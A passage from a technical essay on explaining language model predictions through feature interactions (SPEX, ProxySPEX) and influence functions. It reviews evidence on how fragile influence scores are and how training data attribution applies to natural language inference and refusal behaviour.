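$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle} F(k),$$

where $k$ runs over all subsets of the features and $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts the features of $k$ that the mask keeps. The coefficient $F(k)$ belongs to the subset $k$ as a whole. If masking a feature in the running example leaves the model with its average output, the coefficient of the pair is $\tfrac14$ for the product model and 0 for the adding model. Multiplying by $(-2)^2$ gives the pairwise effects 1 and 0.

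3. Run the model on a structured set of 256 masks. A small Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, and every coefficient of the full transform falls into exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.

4. Find out which subset each large coefficient belongs to. To do this, flip a fixed group of positions in all 256 masks and run the model again. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its features are in the flipped group, so the pattern of signs over several such flips identifies its features. Kang and colleagues take the groups from an error-correcting code, which allows them to decode the pattern even if small coefficients have disturbed some of the signs.

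5. Use three different sets of masks in this way. When one set reveals a coefficient, subtract it from the sums for the others, which may leave another large coefficient on its own. Continue until nothing new appears.

The outcome is a short list of subsets with their coefficients, which together predict the output for any mask. In the main experiments this took 16,128 model calls for inputs of 8 to 11 features and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992. (For inputs of up to 14 features, trying every mask would take fewer calls.)

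Kang and colleagues used 160 film reviews for sentiment classification with DistilBERT, and 100 examples each from the question-answering datasets HotpotQA and DROP with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. The researchers measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

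| Task | Features per input | SPEX | Best single-feature method | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (words) | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP (words) | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | too slow |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
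| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

Kang and colleagues report that SPEX improves on single-feature methods by up to 20% on long inputs. On inputs of 128 features or more, its $R^2$ is higher by 0.04 to 0.24. The largest gain in the table is on the shortest HotpotQA inputs, where no sum of separate sentence effects predicts the model's behaviour well. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, fitting all pairs does slightly better than SPEX.

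The SPEX paper calls $R^2$ "faithfulness", but a random mask removes about half of the features, so the score mostly reflects the model's behavior on texts with half their words missing. The complete query hardly affects it. A second test stays closer to the query by removing only the few features that each method ranks as most influential. On long inputs, removing the features SPEX selected changed the output more than removing those selected by single-feature methods.

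### Fewer model calls

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number in *ProxySPEX* by using a second regularity: when a large set of features has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. For sentiment and image captioning, they took the feature sets with the largest coefficients and dropped one feature at a time from each set. More than 80% of the resulting subsets also had coefficients among the largest.

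An interaction can count as hierarchical even when its parts don't matter separately. In the product model under masking, neither feature has an effect alone, but the coefficients of the voice, the order and the pair all have size $\tfrac14$, so the pair counts as perfectly hierarchical.

ProxySPEX replaces the structured masks with random ones and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and they learn hierarchical functions from relatively little data. ProxySPEX then uses an exact formula to compute the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients predict the outputs almost as well as the full set.

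The tests covered 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 DROP passages of the same length, 50 HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and 50 captioned images. For the question-answering tasks, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists one with 3 billion. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ calls, which is between 9,216 and 36,864 for a 512-word review. They report that their method had an $R^2$ about 15% to 25% higher than the best additive fit and needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX to predict equally well. With $8n\log_2 n$ calls, SPEX identified influential features better than the additive fit on the reviews but not on the other three tasks.

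Thies and colleagues point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which need not be those of the model. Their successor, ProxySHAP, uses the fact that interaction indices are linear:

$$I_v(S) = I_{\hat v}(S) + I_{v-\hat v}(S),$$

where $\hat v$ is the fitted stand-in. A new algorithm computes the first term exactly without the cost growing exponentially with the depth of the trees, and sampling estimates the second. On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, Thies and colleagues report lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. But the second term can make matters worse, since the sampling noise in it grows quickly with the size of the interaction. They recommend including it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, which rules out most passages of text if the features are words. On longer inputs, users must usually trust the trees.

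### Comparing models with human annotations

HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions for each input and calculated what share of the sentences in them people had marked. Whatever the number of model calls, SPEX scored higher than two indices that fit all interactions of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. This is encouraging, but the score measures only overlap with the marked sentences, so it can be high even if the model doesn't combine them the way people do.

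*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) introduces SpanEx, an NLI dataset with annotated interactions between spans of text. It contains 3,865 examples from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Three annotators linked spans in the premise to spans in the hypothesis and classified each link. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would link "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking", both as opposites. Other links join synonyms, or a general term with a more specific one.

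When all three annotators linked the same short SNLI spans, they mostly agreed on the type of link (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.86). But they often chose different spans. Of the short links, 4,046 were marked by only one annotator and 831 by all three. The annotators also knew the correct label and had to follow rules based on it, such as marking at least one pair of opposites in every contradiction. The links therefore record how people justify a known answer, which may differ from how they reach it.

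Ray Choudhury and colleagues fine-tuned six BERT-family models, removed linked spans from the input, and measured how much the probability of the model's original prediction fell per removed word. They compared links of the type that should matter for the label with two baselines. For short spans, removing these links had more effect than removing random phrases in all six combinations of dataset and label. In every combination except entailment in SNLI, it also had more effect than removing one linked span and a random phrase from the other text. For longer spans in FEVER, the baselines mostly had more effect.

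Across three measures and both span lengths, the expected type of link was the most important in 64% of cases and ranked in the upper half in another 31%. Links that the annotators agreed on were also more important to the models.

The models clearly depend on many of the words that people link. But Ray Choudhury and colleagues removed both spans at once and didn't subtract the effects of removing each one separately. Like blanking out tokens, their test can't distinguish the product model from the adding model, so a model that only adds up suspicious words could pass it. Calculating the pairwise effect for the SpanEx links would show whether the models combine the spans.

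### Objections and replies

People don't write sentences with placeholders in them, so an interaction measured on masked text may partly reflect how the model handles placeholders. A high $R^2$ doesn't rule this out, because it is also computed from outputs on masked text. Using only real sentences, as HANS does, avoids the problem, but then someone must already suspect which features matter. Masking also can't remove a feature that isn't a word, such as the order of the names. On the pair about the manager and the secretary, SPEX might report that "was", "by" and the two names interact, and a reader would have to work out that their order matters. It makes sense to use masks to find candidate words and then test them with real sentences.

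The result also depends on the baseline. If we replace unknown features with their values in the pair of identical sentences, the pairwise effect in the product model is 4 instead of 1. If we choose a baseline in which the names are already reversed, the effect is 0, because replacing the order changes nothing. For this reason, Janizek and colleagues average over several baselines from the training set. But the adding model, like any additive model, gets 0 with every fixed baseline. A non-zero effect is therefore good evidence of an interaction, though the effect can be zero despite an interaction if the baseline resembles the query.

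That guarantee fails if the replacements depend on the features we keep, as in the earlier example where passives always have reversed names and actives never do. If half the premises are passive, the model $f = -a$ then gets a pairwise effect of $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, even though it has no interaction.

Sparsity may not hold either, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when it doesn't. Two papers from 2026 support the sparsity assumption for some models and short lists of features. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's output on every masked version of an input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* finds a few strong interactions and many negligible ones in models including LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using 20 prompts for each model-dataset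 pair. Its theoretical argument assumes that the model doesn't rely on interactions among very many features, and that its output doesn't degrade too quickly as more of the input is masked.

Even a small percentage of the possible interactions can be a long list, since 3% of the subsets of 12 words is over 120 interactions. On long inputs, $R^2$ measures how much a short list leaves out. For DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX kept an average of 57 coefficients, which did not explain about half of the variation in the output. The unexplained variation could come from many small interactions or from a few large ones that SPEX missed.

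Finally, measuring an interaction doesn't show which training data produced it. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time, and SPEX found a strong four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two mentions of "trolley" that pushed it towards the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but changing the query can't confirm a claim about training.

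Defenders can reply that what a model does and how it came to do it are separate questions. The same mathematics can address the second question if the features are training examples and $v(S)$ is the output of a model trained only on the examples in $S$. Butler and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, and found near-duplicates whose effects overlapped and images that had more effect together than separately. They needed the outputs of 300,000 models, each trained on a random half of the images, because masking a training example requires a new round of training rather than the single run of a finished model needed to mask a word.

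## How influence functions work and whether they predict retraining

The obvious way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it. Doing that for every example in MNLI would take nearly 400,000 training runs. An influence function replaces those runs with a calculation on the trained model. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

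### From a training example's weight to a score

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $z$. The loss is low when the model confidently predicts the right label. The goal of training is to find the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples, $J(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. To derive the influence function, we calculate how $\hat\theta$ changes when one example counts slightly more in this average.

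1. Give the example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new parameters $\theta(\epsilon)$ minimize $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$.

2. At a minimum the slope is zero, so
$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

3. Differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. With $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\hat\theta$, this gives
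$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

4. Apply the chain rule to the loss on the query $q$:
$$\frac{dL(q,\theta(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang use this last quantity as the score, so for them a positive score means that the example raises the query's loss. We reverse the sign and compute the query's loss with the label that the model predicted:

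$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive score means the example supports the prediction, because giving it more weight would lower the loss on the predicted label. Removing an example is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated increase in the query's loss is $I(z,q)/n$.

An example can score highly without looking much like the query. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang show that examples the model fits badly have more influence, because their gradients are larger. The Hessian accounts for what they call the "resistance" of the other training examples. If changing the parameters to lower the loss on $z$ would raise the loss on many other examples, $z$ has little effect on the parameters.

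### The mean of four numbers

Suppose a model is a single number $\theta$, trained on the data 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, $\hat\theta = 3$. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$, and the gradient for the example 6 is $\theta - y = -3$. Adding weight to the 6 therefore moves $\theta$ at a rate of $3$. Removing the 6 lowers its weight by $\tfrac14$, which should move $\theta$ by $-\tfrac14 \times 3 = -0.75$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual change is $-1$.

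The estimate is too small because it treats the curvature as fixed, while removing the 6 also removes a quarter of the curvature. Dividing $0.75$ by the remaining curvature, which is also $0.75$, gives the right answer. For $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so this error would be negligible for a training set the size of MNLI, and the serious errors in neural networks have other causes.

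Now add a query with the value 5. Its gradient is $3 - 5 = -2$, and the scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 are $-4$, $-2$, $0$ and $6$. The 6 supports the query by pulling the mean towards 5, while the 1 and 2 pull it away. The scores sum to zero because the training gradients sum to zero at a minimum, so an example's influence is always relative to the rest of the data. Removing the 6 should raise the query's loss by $6/4 = 1.5$, but the loss actually rises by 2.5, from 2 to 4.5, because it also curves.

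For the pair about the manager and the secretary, the same calculation on a model trained on MNLI would give one score for each training example. The score has no separate terms for voice, order or the combination of the two. All the features of the query enter through the single gradient $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$, and its product with $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is one number. Koh and Liang also derive a version that differentiates with respect to the training example's input and gives a number for each of its features, but it has no terms for pairs of features either. A person would have to find any interaction that influence functions expose by reading the top-ranked examples.

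### Approximations for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian is invertible there. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't. Their Hessians are also very large. An image network with 25.5 million parameters has a Hessian with about 650 trillion entries.

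Koh and Liang avoid storing it. They first compute $s = H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$ for the query and then take the dot product of $s$ with each training gradient. To find $s$ they need only products of the Hessian with a vector, which cost about as much as a gradient. One method, LiSSA, rests on the series $H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$ and builds up the answer step by step:

$$v_j = v + \bigl(I - \nabla^2 L(z_{s_j},\hat\theta)\bigr)\,v_{j-1},$$

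where $v$ is the query's gradient and each step draws one training example $z_{s_j}$ at random. If the curvature were 0.5 and $v$ were 1, the steps would give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is $1/0.5$. On logistic regression for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate scores, even though the training set had 55,000 images.

Damping deals with a Hessian that has no usable inverse by adding a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so a direction with curvature $h$ contributes $1/(h+\lambda)$ instead of $1/h$. Without damping, a perfectly flat direction would have infinite influence. Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs and ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. This matrix never has negative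 curvature for the usual losses, so damping always makes it invertible.

EK-FAC makes inverting the curvature matrix practical for language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. The layer's curvature then splits into two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means inverting two matrices of 1,000 rows instead of one with a million. Finally, EK-FAC keeps the directions that these two matrices define but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the training gradients.

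Gradient similarity omits the Hessian and scores an example by $\nabla L(q)^\top\nabla L(z)$. TracIn, a well-known version, sums these products over several checkpoints saved during training. Omitting the Hessian reduces computation but can change the sign of an example's score, as Koh and Liang show with a model that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7. Without the Hessian, every training image with the query's label appears to support the prediction, and every image with the other label appears to oppose it. In the full calculation, many images with the query's label oppose the prediction.

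TrackStar, built to trace outputs to pretraining data, lies between the two. It shrinks the gradients with a random projection, rescales them using estimates of curvature, and gives them all the same length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't top every list. Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle to such methods. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient-based attribution on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs, although each speed test scored only 512 training passages.

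### The evidence that the scores are fragile

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression, and the results were also encouraging for a convolutional network with only 2,600 parameters.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. They started with a tiny one trained on the Iris flower data, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. They measured the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects, which is 1 if both rank the examples in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. LiSSA can't have caused these failures,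 since the researchers didn't need it there.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they took two test images for each network, one with the highest loss and one with a mid-range loss. They removed each of the 40 most influential training images one at a time, and each time continued training from the already trained parameters. The table gives Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, ordered roughly by network size.

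| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The accuracy of influence estimates depends heavily on the test example, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a particular prediction. For the small CNN trained on a tenth of MNIST, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Weight decay does not reliably improve accuracy. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for the image with the highest loss was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

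In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in the inverse Hessian and fine-tuning runs that may not have converged. They also argue that a change in the parameters need not show up as a change in the model's behavior. If they are right, a better inverse Hessian won't be enough to fix the problem.

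### What the scores approximate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that the scores are often accurate answers to a question other than the one about retraining. They divide the gap between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one that training reaches if it continues from the finished parameters.
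- Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the finished parameters.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes them even if nobody removes anything.
- The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation.
- LiSSA and similar methods solve for the inverse only approximately.

The first three parts made up most of the gap in every neural network they tested, including a two-layer language model. In that model the third part, unfinished training, was the largest. Bae and colleagues count only the last two as errors. The first three, they argue, separate two legitimate questions, and they define the second question by what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. The PBRF for removing $z$ is the $\theta$ that minimizes

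$$\frac1n\sum_{i} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac1n L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far the output on training example $i$ has moved from the finished model's output. The first term keeps the model's predictions close to its existing ones, the second pushes it to do worse on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. Without the second term, the minimum is exactly $\theta^s$ even if training stopped early, so there is no need to assume convergence.

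In tests on five networks trained on MNIST, the accuracy of influence estimates depended heavily on what they were compared with. Bae and colleagues removed random training examples one at a time and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with the actual changes. The Spearman correlation was between $-0.08$ and $0.12$ for retraining from scratch, between $-0.51$ and $0.58$ for continued training, and between $0.52$ and $0.99$ for the PBRF. The contrast is convincing, but the correlations with retraining would probably be higher for influential examples, because removing a random example usually has little effect. Basu and colleagues had found that the estimates were more accurate for highly ranked examples than for lower-ranked ones.

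Researchers have since widely adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies it to large language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. "Exact" here refers to the derivative, so extrapolating to the effect of removing a training example entirely still adds some error. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) introduces the PBRF after noting that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

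I think Bae and colleagues are right about what the scores measure, which justifies the calculation but not every use of it. The claim "The model gives this answer because that example was in its training set" depends on what a model trained without the example would do, whereas the PBRF describes a model that was trained on the example and then adjusted slightly away from it. The difference may not matter for finding mislabeled examples, a use Bae and colleagues mention. But explanations of where a prediction came from are usually meant as claims about training without the example, and a high correlation with the PBRF supports those claims only weakly.

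### Noise in retraining, and closer estimates

Part of the disagreement may come from the retraining. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both of their test images. They then continued training for the same two passes through the data without removing anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can hide the effect of removing a single image, leaving a difference that no estimator could predict. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also examined the procedures used to validate the scores, since the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

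Two runs on the same data can also differ because of the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) therefore propose predicting how a change in the data shifts the distribution of models that training could produce. They argue that influence functions already do this in a certain limit, even if the loss is not convex. On this view, one retrained model is a limited test of an influence score, because the score predicts a shift in the distribution and the model is only one sample from it.

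MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, instead fixes the randomness in training and differentiates through the actual sequence of training steps, so it needs neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom report estimates that come close to the best possible. This is strong evidence that the failures above come from the approximations used to save computation, and that influence itself can be well defined for a deep network. But the result describes one particular run, and computing it requires replaying that run, which rules out most published language models. Other methods approximate the same idea with less computation. SOURCE estimates how an example's effect passes through later updates, and AdamW-influence also takes into account the internal state of AdamW, a widely used training algorithm.

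### Why redundant examples score low

Even a perfect estimate of what one example does can mislead about a group. Suppose a single weight $w$ determines how strongly a model answers "entailed" when a passive premise has reversed names, and that only $k$ of its 1,000 training examples affect $w$. Each of those has loss $\tfrac12(1-w)^2$, and weight decay adds $0.0005w^2$ to the average loss. We can solve this exactly for one such example and for ten copies of it:

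| | One example | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ after training | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Size of each example's gradient | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Curvature for $w$ | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Estimated fall in $w$ if we remove one | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Actual fall if we remove one | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| Sum of the estimates for all of them | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Actual fall if we remove all of them | 0.50 | 0.91 |

With ten copies, the model has learned the pattern better, yet each copy's estimated effect is only a thirtieth of the single example's. Both factors that Koh and Liang identified contribute. The model fits the copies well, so their gradients are small, and when one copy is removed, the other nine keep $w$ from moving much. The low scores are correct, since removing one copy barely changes $w$. But removing all ten lowers $w$ by eleven times the sum of their scores.

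Influence scores add up over training examples as word scores add up over words. The sum leaves out the interaction between examples that overlap, just as the adding model leaves out the interaction between voice and order. A ranking by influence therefore tends to favour unusual examples over the common kind from which the model learned most of a pattern.

Basu and colleagues suggest testing the scores on large models by removing groups of examples, because the effect of removing one example is too small to distinguish from noise. But Bae and colleagues found, with a small network on MNIST, that the error from straight-line extrapolation rises sharply as the share of removed examples grows. The scores are therefore least accurate for groups large enough to have a measurable effect. This problem affects any test that removes many examples at once, including the one Han and colleagues ran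 on their NLI scores.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Luo and colleagues tested influence scores on current language models by changing the same influential examples in several ways. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the OLMo2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma3 families, on 64,000 instruction-response pairs. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they scored every training example by its estimated effect on the probability of 300 abstentions. They then took the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each group making up 2.5% of the data.

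They deleted the examples in each set, doubled their weight, replaced their responses with refusals, or replaced their responses with statements of willingness to comply. After each change, they retrained the model from the same starting point, with the training examples in the same order. They did the same with random sets of examples.

The scores are supposed to predict the effects of deleting and doubling examples. Neither change gave consistent results, and some effects went in the wrong direction. Using other weights didn't help, nor did using 800 or 3,200 examples. Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced responses with refusals.

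| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Precision fell in most cases, so the models also refused some questions they should have answered. Abstention rose mainly on the two question types Luo and colleagues used to compute the scores.

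In a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test of such refusals, with the data unchanged. Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those that supposedly discouraged it raised the score to 0.863, the opposite of the expected effects. Replacing the responses in the supposedly refusal-encouraging examples with compliant ones lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. On another test, of disguised harmful requests, rewriting the influential examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.346, so the choice of examples mattered little.

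Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find examples that can make a real difference to a behaviour, even though changing the examples' weights doesn't show this. The results also support a simpler explanation: many of the selected examples, from both ends of the ranking, are about unanswerable questions, and teaching a model to refuse 1,600 of those will make it refuse more. Relevance alone doesn't explain the results, because examples chosen by a direct measure of how strongly the model represents a question as unanswerable gave little improvement when rewritten as refusals. But Luo and colleagues suggest that many of those examples already had refusals as responses, which left little to change. A ranking can be good at finding relevant examples with room for change and still be wrong about how the original examples affected the model.

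The last point matters most for explaining predictions. A positive score implies that the example, as it stands, supports the behaviour, but the interventions that tested this most directly didn't confirm it. The experimental setup may explain this. The models were trained for a single pass without weight decay, and earlier work suggests that influence estimates are less reliable under those conditions. The EK-FAC estimate also covered only some of the layers, and sets of 1,600 examples may contain a lot of redundancy. However, these conditions are common in practice.

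The sign of a score can also depend on the model. For each of the other three models, 12% to 15% of Gemma3-4B's lowest-scoring examples were among the highest-scoring. The two OLMo2 models had more overlap, with 41.5% of their highest-scoring examples and 49.5% of their lowest-scoring examples in common.

### Whether attribution methods agree

Because retraining takes so much compute, a weaker check is whether different methods pick out the same examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families. The families use gradients (including an influence function), the model's internal states, separate embedding models that place similar texts close together, and shared words (including BM25, a standard text-search score). They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters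 on each of five datasets, which gave 35 models, and compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents per model.

They measured agreement between methods in several ways, two of which are based on the scores themselves. The first is the rank correlation over all the documents. For the second, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents for each query and trained a simple classifier to predict which document in a pair one method ranks higher, given the difference between another method's scores for the two documents. Guessing would be right half the time.

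Only methods from the same family predicted each other with an accuracy consistently above 0.75. Between families, only pairings of shared-word methods with embedding models exceeded 0.65. The correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Even methods within the gradient family did not always agree. On general instruction data, one version of gradient similarity predicted the influence function's choices with an accuracy of only 0.56, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other datasets. These patterns changed little from one base model to another.

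Schoenegger and Roth also report that gradient similarity and the influence function predict each other well despite negligible rank correlation. They take this to mean that the methods assign similar relative importance to individual documents but rank the full set differently. I doubt this, because the classifier is fitted separately for each query and has a single weight, which may be negative. Two methods that rank the documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore count as predicting each other perfectly. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a moderately strong rank correlation for that query, either positive or negative. For the average correlation to be near zero, the positive and negative cases must roughly cancel, so the methods would often differ on which documents support the prediction.

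The study doesn't involve retraining, so we can't use it to determine which family of methods is right, and methods that agree could share the same error. Its results do mean that the "most influential examples" for a query depend on the method. If BM25 and an influence function rank the training data differently, the difference could come from something the model learned or from the approximations in the influence function, and comparing the two lists isn't enough to determine which.

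## The case for influential examples in natural language inference

The view that influential examples can explain what word scores miss rests largely on experiments by Han and colleagues. They objected that saliency maps can't represent interactions, and that a map may show which words mattered without showing why, which makes it less useful for repairing a model. They thought a ranking of training examples might help with both problems, and tried it on two classifiers, one for sentiment analysis, where single words often settle the answer, and one for NLI.

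### Two small classifiers

Both classifiers were versions of BERT-Base, which has 12 layers. Han and colleagues kept the first eight layers fixed and trained only the last four and the output layer, using only 10,000 training examples per task. Even so, scoring the whole training set for one query took about ten minutes on a GPU.

The sentiment classifier labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right on 89.6% of 872 held-out sentences. The NLI classifier was trained on MNLI with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into "not entailed", and was right on 84.6% of 9,815 held-out pairs. The queries were 50 random sentiment sentences and 30 HANS pairs, with only one pair for each of the 30 HANS templates.

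The researchers computed the scores with the influence formula from the previous section, using the label the model predicted. They then rescaled each query's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Their settings probably made the scores close to plain gradient similarity. LiSSA's series converges only if the curvature isn't too large, so they scaled the Hessian down by a factor of 10,000. They chose a damping term of 0.003 so that the calculation would converge in a reasonable time, and they report that it converged within 2,500 steps. That seems possible only if they added the 0.003 after the scaling, because otherwise 2,500 steps would remove less than 0.1% of the error in a flat direction. But adding 0.003 after the scaling is equivalent to adding 30 to the original curvature. Every direction with a curvature far below 30 then gets nearly the same factor, $1/30$, so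 the Hessian has little effect on the ranking. Losing the Hessian's effect can change the sign of a score, as Koh and Liang's example of the digits 1 and 7 showed.

### Removing a tenth of the training data

To check the scores, Han and colleagues removed 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples for each query, retrained the model, and measured the change in its confidence in the original prediction. They repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives average changes in percentage points.

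| Examples removed | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores (supporting the prediction) | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
| Lowest scores (opposing it) | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
| Random | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

In both tasks, removing the supporting examples lowered confidence much more than removing random ones. Han and colleagues conclude that influence functions behave "reasonably and reliably" for BERT. The results suggest that the top-ranked examples, taken a thousand at a time, support the prediction. The evidence about opposing examples is weaker, because in NLI the difference between removing them and removing random examples is within the margins of error.

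The experiment has no control for labels. If most of the top 1,000 examples have the predicted label, removing them makes that label rarer, which could lower the model's confidence in it whatever else the examples have in common. About a third of MNLI pairs are entailed, so removing 1,000 entailed pairs from a set of 10,000 would reduce their share from about 33% to 26%. Removing 1,000 random examples with the predicted label would have shown how much of the 11.62-point fall comes from the change in label balance. The test also provides little evidence about the few examples that a person would read as an explanation.

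### Where saliency and influence part ways

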